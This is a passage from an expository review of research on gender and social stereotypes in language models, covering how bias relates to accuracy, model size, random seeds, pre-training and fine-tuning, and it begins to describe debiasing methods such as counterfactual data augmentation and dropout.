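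The direction of the gendered errors is more informative, since random errors would split evenly between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical. From the smallest to the largest model, the stereotypical share of gendered errors rose from 85% to 100% in DeBERTa, from 65% to 95% in RoBERTa and from 56% to 94% in T5. The largest models made few errors, though, so their percentages are based on small numbers.

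It is less clear whether stereotypical errors became rarer. DeBERTa-xlarge made fewer gendered errors than DeBERTa-base, so its total errors must have been below 49% of the smaller model's (20/41). It made fewer stereotypical errors only if its total was below about 41% (17/41). If the total was between those figures, the larger model would have a better parity score but make more stereotypical errors. For RoBERTa, the corresponding limits are 77% and 52%.

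Tal and colleagues tested RoBERTa and T5 for gender bias before fine-tuning. They measured how strongly each model preferred "he" or "she" in the sentence "[blank] worked as a/an [occupation]", after correcting for the model's general preference for one pronoun. In both families, the average preference for the stereotypical pronoun grew with model size. A larger model can therefore associate gender with work more strongly and still make fewer gendered errors, because it more often correctly identifies who the pronoun refers to.

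### The same accuracy with different amounts of bias

Large and small models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so models that differ only in their random seed allow a cleaner comparison. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) pre-trained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each of two tasks, giving 100 models per task.

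In one task, the model rated how similar two sentences were. To measure reliance on gender, D'Amour and colleagues compared its ratings for sentences such as these:

gender association of "doctor" = similarity of "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" − similarity of "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking"

They repeated this for many professions and correlated the results with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. For the other task, working out who a pronoun referred to, they used Winogender sentences and measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the probability the model gave to the profession.

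| Task | Task score | Correlation with employment statistics | Spearman correlation between task score and reliance on gender (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | .87 to .90 | .30 to .70 | .21 (.00 to .40) |
| Pronouns | .960 to .965 | .26 to .51 | .08 (−.13 to .28) |

Accuracy on the pronoun task varied by half a percentage point across the models, but the highest correlation with employment statistics was nearly twice the lowest. Earlier research found a similar range of correlations, .31 to .55, among entirely different types of model.

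D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the training data equally well and chance determines which one training produces. They take the weak link between accuracy and gender associations to mean that a model can be accurate without strong gender associations. They also examined where 20 fine-tuned copies of the same pre-trained BERT disagreed. The largest pattern of disagreement accounted for 22% of the variation and partly followed gender stereotypes. Only some copies treated "man" and "nurse", or "woman" and "mechanic", as contradictory.

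These results are good evidence that accuracy does not determine bias, but weaker evidence about what happens when accuracy rises substantially. All 100 models had finished training and scored about the same. A relationship that is obvious as accuracy rises from 50% to 66% could be undetectable within a range of half a point. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because the 20 models that share a pre-training run are not independent. The correlation with employment statistics measures how consistently a model's associations follow those statistics, so it can be high even if the associations are tiny.

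The seed can matter just as much in a practical task. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned 14 language models to flag toxic posts in two datasets, Jigsaw and HateXplain. They compared posts that mention a sensitive topic, such as religion, with posts that do not. Their fairness measure, equalized odds, is

the larger of |TPR₁ − TPR₂| and |FPR₁ − FPR₂|

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of toxic posts the model catches. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags. The numbers 1 and 2 stand for the two groups of posts, and a perfectly fair model scores zero.

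Two models can be equally accurate but score differently on this measure. In an invented example, both models catch 80% of toxic posts in each group. The first flags 20% of harmless posts in each group, while the second flags 35% of those that mention religion and 5% of those that do not. If the groups are the same size, the models make the same number of mistakes, but the first scores 0 and the second scores .30.

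On HateXplain, DeBERTa-large's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless posts) was between .79 and .80 depending on the random seed, while its equalized odds score for religion ranged from .11 to .30. Several models' scores varied by .15 or more across seeds, as much as the scores of the 14 models in the main comparison differed from each other. On Jigsaw, a much larger dataset, the seed changed the score by no more than about .05.

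Larger models were slightly fairer. The correlation between model size and equalized odds was −.36 on Jigsaw and −.19 on HateXplain, so size accounted for only about 13% and 4% of the variation.

The amount of training data also affected fairness separately from accuracy. On Jigsaw, fairness generally kept improving with more data even after accuracy had levelled off, while on HateXplain fairness fluctuated. Baldini and colleagues averaged these results over about 11 seeds, so the improvement on Jigsaw is unlikely to be due to chance variation in a single run.

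Unlike a name-substitution test, this measure compares posts that differ in much more than one word. The toxicity of posts that mention religion may also be harder to judge, so some of the gap could come from the posts themselves. The posts cannot explain the differences between seeds, however, because every version of a model was tested on the same ones.

### Correlations across many models

*A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance* (Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala, 2023) examined 39 masked language models, the type that includes BERT and RoBERTa. It compared the models' preference for stereotypical sentences on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs with their performance on GLUE (nine language-understanding tasks) and TweetEval (seven tasks about tweets).

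The table gives the Spearman correlations. An asterisk marks a p-value below .05.

| | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE performance | .487* | .286 |
| TweetEval performance | .304 | .214 |

All four correlations are positive, so better models tended to prefer stereotypical sentences more often, but only the correlation between GLUE and StereoSet is significant. Zhou and colleagues excluded five models with suspiciously low scores from the GLUE and TweetEval comparisons. With the remaining 34, the 95% confidence intervals for the GLUE correlations run from about .18 to .71 for StereoSet and from −.06 to .57 for CrowS-Pairs. These intervals overlap so much that the relationship may well be the same on both tests.

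One reason for caution is that a poor language model can score close to the ideal of 50. Averages for the five best-performing models of each depth suggest that this matters here:

| Layers in the model | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias | GLUE performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55.1 | 53.4 | 76.3 |
| 12 | 60.4 | 57.5 | 81.2 |
| 24 | 60.1 | 59.3 | 82.2 |

The smallest models have the lowest bias and the weakest performance. From 12 to 24 layers, GLUE performance improves by a point and the StereoSet score hardly changes. Much of the correlation between performance and bias on StereoSet could therefore come from the weakest models.

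Many of the 34 models are also versions of BERT or RoBERTa with different sizes or training text, so they are less varied than 34 unrelated models would be. The multilingual models tended to be less biased than the English ones, which complicates the comparison. Chance in pre-training adds noise too. When D'Amour and colleagues tested their five copies of BERT on StereoSet, the combined scores differed by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time.

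Even a strong correlation here would not show that more accurate models make more stereotyped errors, because Zhou and colleagues measured bias in the pre-trained models but performance in copies fine-tuned for each task. A preference for stereotypical sentences may not persist after fine-tuning, and the Winogender results show that it does not necessarily lead to more mistakes.

### Question answering

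Parrish and colleagues measured bias in the answers themselves. They fine-tuned two sizes each of RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 on a general set of multiple-choice questions and then tested them on BBQ. They also tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on eight question-answering datasets.

Stereotypes affected some of the models' answers even when the text contained the answer. On these questions, the models were on average up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted a stereotype than when it conflicted with one. The difference exceeded five points for most models on questions about gender.

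On ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown", a larger share of the more capable models' errors were stereotyped. The share was 56% for RoBERTa-base, 59% for RoBERTa-large, 62% for DeBERTaV3-base, 68% for DeBERTaV3-large and 76% to 77% for UnifiedQA, depending on the question format. For an unbiased model, the share would be 50% whatever its accuracy, so this trend is stronger evidence than the growing share of gendered errors on Winogender.

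RoBERTa-base had the lowest overall accuracy, 61.4%, compared with 77.8% for UnifiedQA. But it was more accurate than the other models on most types of ambiguous question, because it answered "unknown" more readily, whether or not that was right. It also made fewer stereotyped errors on those types of question.

UnifiedQA and DeBERTaV3-large relied on gender stereotypes more often when choosing between names, such as "Robert", than when choosing between labels, such as "man".

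In *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, Li, Khot and colleagues (2020) removed the "unknown" option. Their test, UnQover, gives a model a sentence such as "Gerald lives in the same city with Jennifer" and asks who was a hunter. Nothing in the sentence favours either person, so a consistent preference must come from the model.

Measuring that preference takes some care, because the models often favoured a person's position in the sentence or ignored the meaning of the question. Li and colleagues therefore asked each question with the names in both orders, and also asked the opposite question, "Who can never be a hunter?" For each person, they subtracted the average probability of being chosen as the answer to the opposite question from the average for the original one:

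Gerald: (.26 + .54)/2 − (.35 + .12)/2 ≈ .16

Jennifer: (.73 + .45)/2 − (.62 + .86)/2 = −.15

The model's preference for Gerald as the hunter is half the difference between the two results, or about .16. The paper reports .31, which is the difference before halving. Jennifer would have seemed the more likely hunter, by .73 to .26, from the original question and the first order alone.

Li and colleagues tested five models for bias about gender, nationality, ethnicity and religion. They tested the models before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on either SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) or NewsQA (questions about news stories). The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa usually had stronger biases than the smaller ones.

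The effect of fine-tuning was less predictable. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, became much less biased after training on either SQuAD or NewsQA. Both sizes of RoBERTa became more biased about gender and nationality. Models trained on NewsQA were less biased than those trained on SQuAD for all four topics, and for ethnicity and religion they were also less biased than before fine-tuning. Because learning to answer questions increased bias in some cases and reduced it in others, it is doubtful that higher accuracy on Social IQa automatically raises or lowers bias.

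Some of the increases in the bias score may reflect greater confidence. The score uses the model's raw probabilities, so doubling every probability doubles the score even if the model prefers the same people by the same ratio. On the gender questions, fine-tuning on SQuAD roughly doubled the average probability of the two names. Li and colleagues reasonably regard a more confident preference as a stronger bias, but greater confidence doesn't necessarily change the model's answers. When they counted only how often a model preferred one person, all the models were about equally biased. Greater confidence would not explain the decreases after training on NewsQA, which probably reflect a real change in preferences.

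### Making the text harder to understand

Another way to vary accuracy is to change the text instead of the model, as Marcuzzi and colleagues did by adding learner mistakes to WinoBias. This comparison is useful because the model's size, training and weights stay the same.

Mistakes in the text reduced accuracy most where a stereotype offered a plausible alternative answer. When about 30% of the words contained mistakes, the five models lost 8.7 to 11.3 percentage points of accuracy on sentences that conflict with a gender stereotype, but only 3.5 to 5.8 points on sentences that fit one. Losses were also small in tests where stereotypes could not supply the answer, at 2.9 to 4.6 points on general-knowledge questions and 0 to 4.6 points on BBQ questions whose text contained the answer.

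In one example, a carpenter stopped a housekeeper and helped "him". On the clean sentence, Mistral 3.2 24B correctly chose the housekeeper as the person helped all ten times. After Marcuzzi and colleagues added mistakes that left the sentence readable, the model gave more weight to the stereotype. It chose the carpenter eight times out of ten, and one of its explanations was that housekeepers are typically female. When the sentence had the same mistakes but "her" instead of "him", it chose the housekeeper every time.

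The effect also depended on the kind of mistake. Wrong, missing or extra prepositions lowered scores by an average of 4.1 points on sentences that fit the stereotype and 12.4 on those that conflict with it. A mixture of all four kinds of mistake lowered scores by 4.8 and 9.8 points. Prepositions help to show who did what to whom, and a model needs this information to override a stereotype. A general loss of comprehension is therefore only part of the explanation.

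The same data can also be used to compare the models. Every error on a sentence that conflicts with a stereotype is a stereotyped error, so the accuracy figures give the stereotyped share directly.

| Model | Errors, clean text (%) | Stereotyped share, clean text (%) | Errors, damaged text (%) | Stereotyped share, damaged text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 79 | 32.3 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.3 | 76 | 26.5 | 72 |
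| Mistral 3.2 24B | 13.3 | 80 | 21.0 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.4 | 77 | 16.6 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 75 | 15.2 | 70 |

On clean text, the most accurate model made about a quarter as many errors as the least accurate, and between 75% and 80% of each model's errors were stereotyped. The more accurate models therefore made far fewer stereotyped errors in total. On Winogender and on ambiguous BBQ questions, by contrast, the stereotyped share of errors rose with capability.

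Damaging the text raised the number of stereotyped errors in all five models but slightly lowered their share of all errors. Weaker comprehension leads to more stereotyped errors because the model works out fewer of the answers. It does not seem to make the model follow the stereotype more often when it fails.

When Marcuzzi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on commonsense questions, accuracy and bias did not always improve together. Training on questions with learner mistakes raised accuracy on new, clean questions of the same type from 61.5% to 63.8%. The gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in clean WinoBias barely changed, from 29.2 to 28.6 points. On ambiguous BBQ questions about gender, without the "unknown" option, the excess of stereotypical over anti-stereotypical answers rose from 17.3% to 23.0%, but not significantly. Training on clean questions raised accuracy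 to 62.6% and slightly reduced both the WinoBias gap, to 27.4 points, and the BBQ excess, to 16.0%.

### From differences between models to changes during training

Two effects can explain most of these results. Models with better comprehension guess less often, so they make fewer stereotyped errors. More capable models may also learn stronger associations in pre-training and follow them more consistently when they do guess, which would raise the share of errors that are stereotyped.

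WinoBias results mainly reflect comprehension, because the sentence always contains the answer. UnQover and the ambiguous BBQ questions do not contain the answer, so the model's associations have more influence. Winogender errors reflect both comprehension and associations, which would explain why parity improved while the remaining errors became more stereotypical. However, the effect of stronger associations is not universal. The stereotyped share was nearly constant across the five recent models on WinoBias, and larger models were slightly fairer at detecting toxic posts.

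The relationship between accuracy and bias across finished models can be the opposite of the relationship within each model during fine-tuning. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a small model's accuracy from 50% to 60% and reduces its bias gap from 6 points to 4. It raises a larger model's accuracy from 65% to 75% and reduces its gap from 9 points to 7. Bias falls as accuracy rises in both runs, but the larger model ends up both more accurate and more biased than the small one, so comparing only the finished models would suggest that accuracy increases bias.

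The reasons for low accuracy also differ. A small model that has finished training makes mistakes because it has learned less about language or the task. BERT at the start of fine-tuning makes mistakes because its scoring layer is untrained, and it may start to use both the events in the scene and the stereotypes as that layer improves. A trained model given damaged text makes mistakes because some of the clues are missing. Three such models could all score 50% and make quite different mistakes.

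Model size also stays fixed during fine-tuning, so it cannot explain a change from one epoch to the next. The UnQover results suggest that the direction of any change depends on the starting model and the training questions. The weak correlation between accuracy and bias among BERT models with different seeds does not rule out a strong link within each run. All of those models could have become less biased as they learned the task but still ended with different amounts of bias at the same accuracy.

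## When bias is learned and whether fine-tuning changes it

A model's bias could stay flat during fine-tuning if the model had learned its stereotypes earlier and nothing in the fine-tuning data weakened them. That would explain the bottleneck that Jeoung and colleagues inferred from ten epochs of training. Recent studies of general-purpose models partly support this explanation. They found that a preference for stereotypical sentences forms early in pre-training and that later stages barely change its average size. But a 2022 study of classifiers found much the same biases with and without pre-training, which suggests that the biases came from the fine-tuning data. These findings are compatible because a model can learn the same stereotype from pre-training or fine-tuning data, and the studies measured different things.

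### Bias appears early in pre-training

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, mostly from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families with public checkpoints. After pre-training, OLMo 2 goes through a shorter stage of training on other data (mid-training). Post-training follows in three steps: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

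The bias score is the percentage of 1,677 CrowS-Pairs items on which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, after adjusting for length. The table compares this score with two measures of ability for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion parameters. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and its score is roughly the average probability the model assigns to the correct word. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

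| Stage | Bias score (%) | LAMBADA | ARC accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1 | .000 | 23.7 |
| Pre-training, step 10,000 | 54.9 | .073 | 25.5 |
| Pre-training, step 130,000 | 58.1 | .151 | 32.0 |
| End of pre-training | 59.7 | .210 | 37.0 |
| End of mid-training | 59.8 | .185 | 39.1 |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 59.1 | .179 | 36.0 |
| After preference training | 59.9 | .161 | 40.2 |
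| Final model | 59.7 | .161 | 41.0 |

Nearly nine tenths of the rise in bias during pre-training came in the first 130,000 steps (about 7% of all steps). The model kept improving on both tests for the rest of pre-training, while its bias score rose by less than two points. After pre-training, the bias score stayed almost level. The difference between 59.1% and 59.9% is 14 sentence pairs, and each score has a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The larger OLMo 2 models and Pythia showed a similar pattern.

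The overall score combines changes in opposite directions. Between the end of mid-training and the final model, the gender score rose from 62.2% to 65.6%, while the race score fell from 60.0% to 56.3%. These changes are also small, amounting to 11 and 19 sentence pairs.

An untrained model has no stereotypes, so its starting score of 46.1% reflects accidental features of the sentences. For religion, the untrained model scored only 21%. Some of the early rise is therefore a move away from an arbitrary starting point.

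### Correlations between two rising curves

Yahia and colleagues calculated Pearson correlations between bias scores and LAMBADA scores across several sets of OLMo 2 checkpoints. The correlations ranged from .89 to .96 for CrowS-Pairs and from .80 to .91 for StereoSet.

These high correlations are weak evidence of a connection, because both scores rise early in training and then level off. The highest, .96, comes from the first ten checkpoints of the main run, two of which had almost no training. Without those two, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is .78. From step 40,000 to the end of pre-training, it is about .65.

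Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next is a stricter test, since it removes the shared upward trend. From step 40,000 on, that correlation is .01. Random fluctuation in both scores could hide a weak link, but there is no sign that bias rises sharply when language ability does.

### The link to word co-occurrence

Comparing test items within each checkpoint avoids this problem. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns the rest of the language, by picking up which words tend to appear together. If so, its preferences should be strongest where the associations in its training text are strongest.

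They measured association with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log₂ [probability of the two words together / (probability of the first × probability of the second)]

Two words count as appearing together if they are within 40 words of each other. One test item pairs a sentence saying Italy is full of "lazy" people with one saying it is full of "diligent" people. Suppose "lazy" appears with "Italy" twice as often as expected by chance, and "diligent" half as often. The PMIs are then 1 and −1, a difference of 2 in favour of the stereotype.

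At each checkpoint, Yahia and colleagues correlated this difference with the model's preference across all items, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, OLMo 2 and Pythia showed a significant positive correlation, which lasted through post-training in OLMo 2. Each correlation compares items at a single checkpoint, so a shared trend over time cannot produce it. But the correlation doesn't prove that co-occurrence causes the bias, because words that appear together are also related in meaning.

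Changing the pre-training text had less predictable effects. In a comparison of 25 data mixtures, removing Reddit posts moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores on the two tests in opposite directions. Two models, each trained on a different large text collection, scored 61.0% and 61.9% on StereoSet, while a model trained on a mixture of the two collections scored 63.5%.

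### Swapping internal states between models

A stable score could hide a change in how the model produces it. To check, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, which runs a sentence through a model three times. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", which weakens the preference for the stereotype. The third keeps the noise but restores the model's original internal values at one word and one layer. If the preference returns, those values help to cause it:

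recovery = (restored preference − noisy preference) / (normal preference − noisy preference)

Preference here is the average difference in log probability between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. If it is .20 normally, .05 with noise and .17 after the repair, the repair recovers .12 of the .15 lost, or 80%.

The researchers then restored values from a different model, putting those from a pre-trained model into its post-trained version and vice versa. In small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, these values restored the preference about as well as the model's own. The same words and layers also mattered before and after post-training. The strength of the preference changed modestly and in no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

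This is good evidence that post-training leaves the mechanisms behind these preferences in place, but weaker evidence that bias is unusually resistant to change. Post-training may leave most of a model's representations intact, in which case borrowed values would work equally well for sentences unrelated to stereotypes.

### Fluctuations behind a stable average

Individual associations are much less stable than the averages. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) tracked how BERT and RoBERTa filled the blank in sentences like "[blank] is a nurse". For each of 923 professions, they divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". They looked only at the second half of pre-training, well after RoBERTa's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) had mostly stopped falling.

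The ratios kept changing, and in RoBERTa their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) ranged from .21 to .95, depending on the profession. A ratio that averages 3 would typically move up or down by about 0.6 at the low end of that range and by nearly 3 at the high end. Ratios for professions that are common in the training text fluctuated about as much as those for rare ones.

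The random seed also affected the professions' average ratios. Across five BERT models that differed only in their seed, these ratios correlated at about .60, so one model's ratios would predict only about 36% of the variation in another's.

These results don't contradict the plateau. CrowS-Pairs only counts which of two sentences is more probable, so a ratio can fall from 5 to 2 without changing the count, and averaging over many items smooths out other fluctuations. Tang and Jiang also used very short templates, and a ratio exaggerates small changes when "she" has a low probability. Still, given their findings, a single checkpoint may be misleading when a test uses a small set of names or occupations.

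Some biases may also appear late in training. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters whether workers in WinoBias sentences were "male", "female" or "not specified". After about 80,000 of 143,000 steps, the model became more confident and more accurate when the answer was "male" than when it was "female". The gap on their measure, which compares the model's probabilities with the right answer, was .05 at that point and .73 at the end. Stopping training around step 80,000 would have lowered accuracy on LAMBADA by 1.7%. A simpler count of stereotypical answers hardly changed.

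Given that count, the late gap may instead mean that the model developed a general preference for the word "male", whatever the occupation, which is a bias but not a stereotype about work. The result also comes from one training run, because the five seeds changed only the order of the answer choices.

### A shift towards women that leaves the stereotypes in place

Post-training can change a model's behaviour substantially without removing its stereotypes. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B write 9,600 short narratives about people in 15 occupations. The prompts gave an occupation and education level but no gender. A second model then identified each character's gender, and it was right 90.5% of the time on narratives whose gender was known.

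Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times in the final model. If half of the pre-trained model's scientists were women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share to 76%, but if 5% of its carpenters were women, the share would rise only to 14%.

Occupation remained the strongest influence on a character's gender. The odds that a character was a woman were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, but .006 times as high for carpenters. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the share of characters who were women was higher than women's share of US employment in that occupation. A model can therefore over-represent women on average and still strongly associate carpentry with men.

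The fine-tuning data offer no obvious explanation. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the roughly 2.1 million examples, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. This weakens the idea that a model simply copies the gender balance of its fine-tuning data.

Some of the first jump may come from the prompts, because the pre-trained model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction to write about someone. The steady rise through post-training is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals for the three later checkpoints overlap heavily. The statistical model estimates one average shift for all the occupations, so it does not test whether the size of the shift differed between them.

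### Crossing pre-trained models with instruction data

The most direct way to compare pretraining and fine-tuning as sources of bias is to swap the instruction data between models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three seeds per combination, and scored the results on 32 cognitive biases. One is the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate.

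Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model had more similar bias scores than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that the bias did not come mainly from the instruction data. Grouping by pre-trained model gave a silhouette score of .104, compared with .028 for grouping by instruction data and .014 for random groups. This score measures how well a grouping fits, where 1 means tight, separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

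Even .104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped a great deal. The two models differ in size and architecture as well as in pre-training text, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

A bias that originates in pre-training may not be visible until after fine-tuning. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability distorts logical judgement, OLMo scored .04 before its original fine-tuning and −.32 after it, while T5 went from −.03 to .50. When models from each family were fine-tuned on the other's data, most kept their own family's sign, negative for OLMo and positive for T5. Pre-training therefore seems to have set the direction of the bias, and fine-tuning made it visible.

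It is uncertain how far this applies to social bias. The 32 biases include stereotyping and in-group bias, but the main analysis combines them with tendencies such as anchoring and loss aversion, which have little to do with social groups. The two instruction datasets also cover many kinds of task. A narrower dataset, in which gender or race correlates with particular answers, could have a much stronger effect.

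### When the fine-tuning data are enough

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied narrower datasets of this kind. They tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, that stereotypes from pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour on a task after fine-tuning.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies, with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. For each occupation, they measured bias as the ratio between the shares of women's and men's biographies that the model classified correctly, where gender was based on whether the biography originally used "she" or "he". For comments, they measured how much more often the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned a term such as "gay" or "Jewish".

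Steed and colleagues then altered the pre-trained model, the fine-tuning data or both, and measured how strongly the resulting pattern of bias correlated with the original one. A correlation of 1 means the same occupations or identity terms fared badly to the same relative degree.

| Change | Correlation, biographies | Correlation, comments |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | .93 | .64 |
| Strong debiasing of the word representations before fine-tuning | .96 | – |
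| Equal numbers of women's and men's biographies in each occupation | .94 | – |
| No toxic comments mentioning the identity terms | – | .99 |
| No comments at all mentioning the identity terms | – | .93 |
| No such comments and no pre-training | – | .09 |

A RoBERTa trained only on the biographies had almost the same pattern of bias on them as the pre-trained one, so pre-training was not necessary for the bias. With or without debiasing, the model was 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon's occupation correctly if the surgeon was male.

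The fine-tuning data were not necessary for the bias either. In the rows on comments, the pre-trained model's pattern of bias hardly changed when the training comments never mentioned the identity terms. Only removing both sources of bias eliminated it. Changing one source often has little effect because the other can supply the same stereotype.

Steed and colleagues put more weight on the fine-tuning data, based on a regression. Bias in the pre-trained model alone explained 3% of the variation in bias on the biographies. Adding the share of women in each occupation's training biographies raised this to 50%. For comments, adding the share of each term's mentions that were toxic raised the explained variation from 7% to 29%.

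These figures suggest that the fine-tuning data plays a large role, but for comments they leave most of the variation unexplained. They also cannot fully separate the effect of the fine-tuning data from that of pre-training. The share of women among surgeons in the biographies is similar to their share in the pre-training text, because both come largely from the web. When the two overlap, the effect in a regression is attributed to whichever is measured better, and a dataset's balance is easier to measure than a model's internal associations.

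### Preferences between sentences and errors on a task

The findings appear to conflict partly because the studies measured bias differently. Yahia and colleagues used models that still predict words and compared the probabilities they gave to sentences. They also tried BBQ, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, and the smaller models favoured particular answer letters, which could push the bias score towards zero. The plateau they found is therefore mainly in the models' preferences between sentences. Steed and colleagues measured the mistakes of classifiers with a new output layer.

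Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias after Prompting* that many of the earlier disagreements arose because bias was measured differently before and after a model was adapted. They used the same measure both times, the difference in how often a model picks an occupation when a WinoBias sentence has a male rather than a female pronoun. Across 40 occupations, the differences before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions) had a correlation of .99 for Mistral 7B and .98 for Falcon 40B.

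A correlation this high does not mean that the amount of bias stayed the same. If every occupation's bias fell by half, the correlation would be 1. Accuracy rose from 78% to 85% in Mistral and from 73% to 87% in Falcon, and the error rates, calculated here from the published accuracies, show what happened to the mistakes:

| Model | Errors when the stereotype fits (%) | Errors when it conflicts (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Stereotyped share of errors (%) |
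|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before | 7 | 37 | 30 | 84 |
| Mistral, after | 4 | 26 | 22 | 87 |
| Falcon, before | 15 | 39 | 24 | 72 |
| Falcon, after | 3 | 22 | 19 | 88 |

Mistral and Falcon both made fewer stereotyped errors after instruction tuning, but stereotypes accounted for a larger share of the remaining errors. On ambiguous sentences, where comprehension cannot settle the answer, average bias fell from 52% to 46% in Mistral but rose slightly in Falcon, from 38% to 40%. These results fit the idea that training improves comprehension but leaves most of the underlying associations unchanged. If so, the same model would improve on a test of errors but plateau on a test of preferences.

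A third kind of measure compares how well a model works for different groups of users. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that this performance can be unrelated to a model's associations. They imagine a town where people from the south use "northern" as an insult. If a developer removes the word's negative association, the model misreads complaints written by southerners and works no better for northerners. They also found no correlation between measures of association bias and fairness across widely used language models. Name substitution in Social IQa concerns the people in the text, not its writers, so it provides little evidence about fairness to users.

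The classifiers are the closer comparison for Social IQa, because BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 also gain a new scoring layer and train on a single task. But biographies strongly link gender to occupation, while many names in the Social IQa examples are used by both women and men. If the questions rarely link gender to particular answers, fine-tuning on them would do little to teach new gender stereotypes or correct old ones. The results for identity terms suggest that associations from pre-training would then survive, even as better comprehension reduced the number of errors.

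Testing this would require a version of the swap experiment on Social IQa. A researcher could fine-tune pre-trained and untrained copies of one model, each on the original questions and on a version with the names reassigned at random, using several seeds. If stereotyped errors came from the pre-trained weights, they should persist when the names are reassigned and disappear without pre-training. If they came from the questions, they should disappear when the names are reassigned and persist without pre-training. The untrained copies would probably be much less accurate, as they were on the Wikipedia comments (67% against 94%), so the comparison would need to measure the share of errors that are stereotyped as well as their number.

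## Reducing bias directly and what it costs in accuracy

Most of the evidence so far comes from raising a model's accuracy and measuring how its bias changes. In debiasing experiments, researchers instead change the data, the training or the model to reduce bias, then check whether accuracy falls. On Social IQa, four common methods left accuracy almost unchanged but also left most of the measured bias in place. Other tests show larger reductions in bias, with side effects ranging from almost none to a severe loss of language ability.

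### How much accuracy debiasing should cost

Even perfect debiasing can lower accuracy a little, because a stereotype sometimes points to the right answer. Suppose again that a language model either follows a stereotype or guesses among three choices when it cannot work out the answer. Let u be the share of questions it cannot work out, r how often it follows the stereotype on those questions, and s how often the stereotype is right. A guess is right one time in three, so a model that stops following the stereotype loses

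loss of accuracy = u × r × (s − 1/3)

With u at 60%, r at 20% and s at 50%, debiasing lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points. If better comprehension halves u, the loss falls to 1 point. Debiasing doesn't change accuracy if the stereotype is right exactly a third of the time, and it raises accuracy if the stereotype is right less often.

Debiasing should barely lower accuracy on Social IQa. The right answer doesn't depend on the name, so using a stereotype about the name has no obvious advantage over guessing. A large fall in accuracy would therefore suggest that the method had damaged something else, such as the model's ability to follow the text.

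### Four debiasing methods

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared several methods, including four that researchers have also tried on Social IQa.

Counterfactual data augmentation balances the text a model learns from. A program finds sentences with gendered words and adds a copy of each with those words swapped. For a sentence about a doctor and "his" syringe, it adds one with "her" syringe. For religion, the program might swap "church" with "mosque". Meade and colleagues continued each model's pre-training for 2,000 steps on augmented sentences from a tenth of English Wikipedia.

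Dropout is a standard training technique that randomly switches off some of a model's internal values at each step, which stops the model from depending too heavily on any of them. To reduce bias, researchers continue pre-training with a higher dropout rate than usual, hoping that the interruptions will weaken unwanted links between words. The method does not target bias against any particular group.

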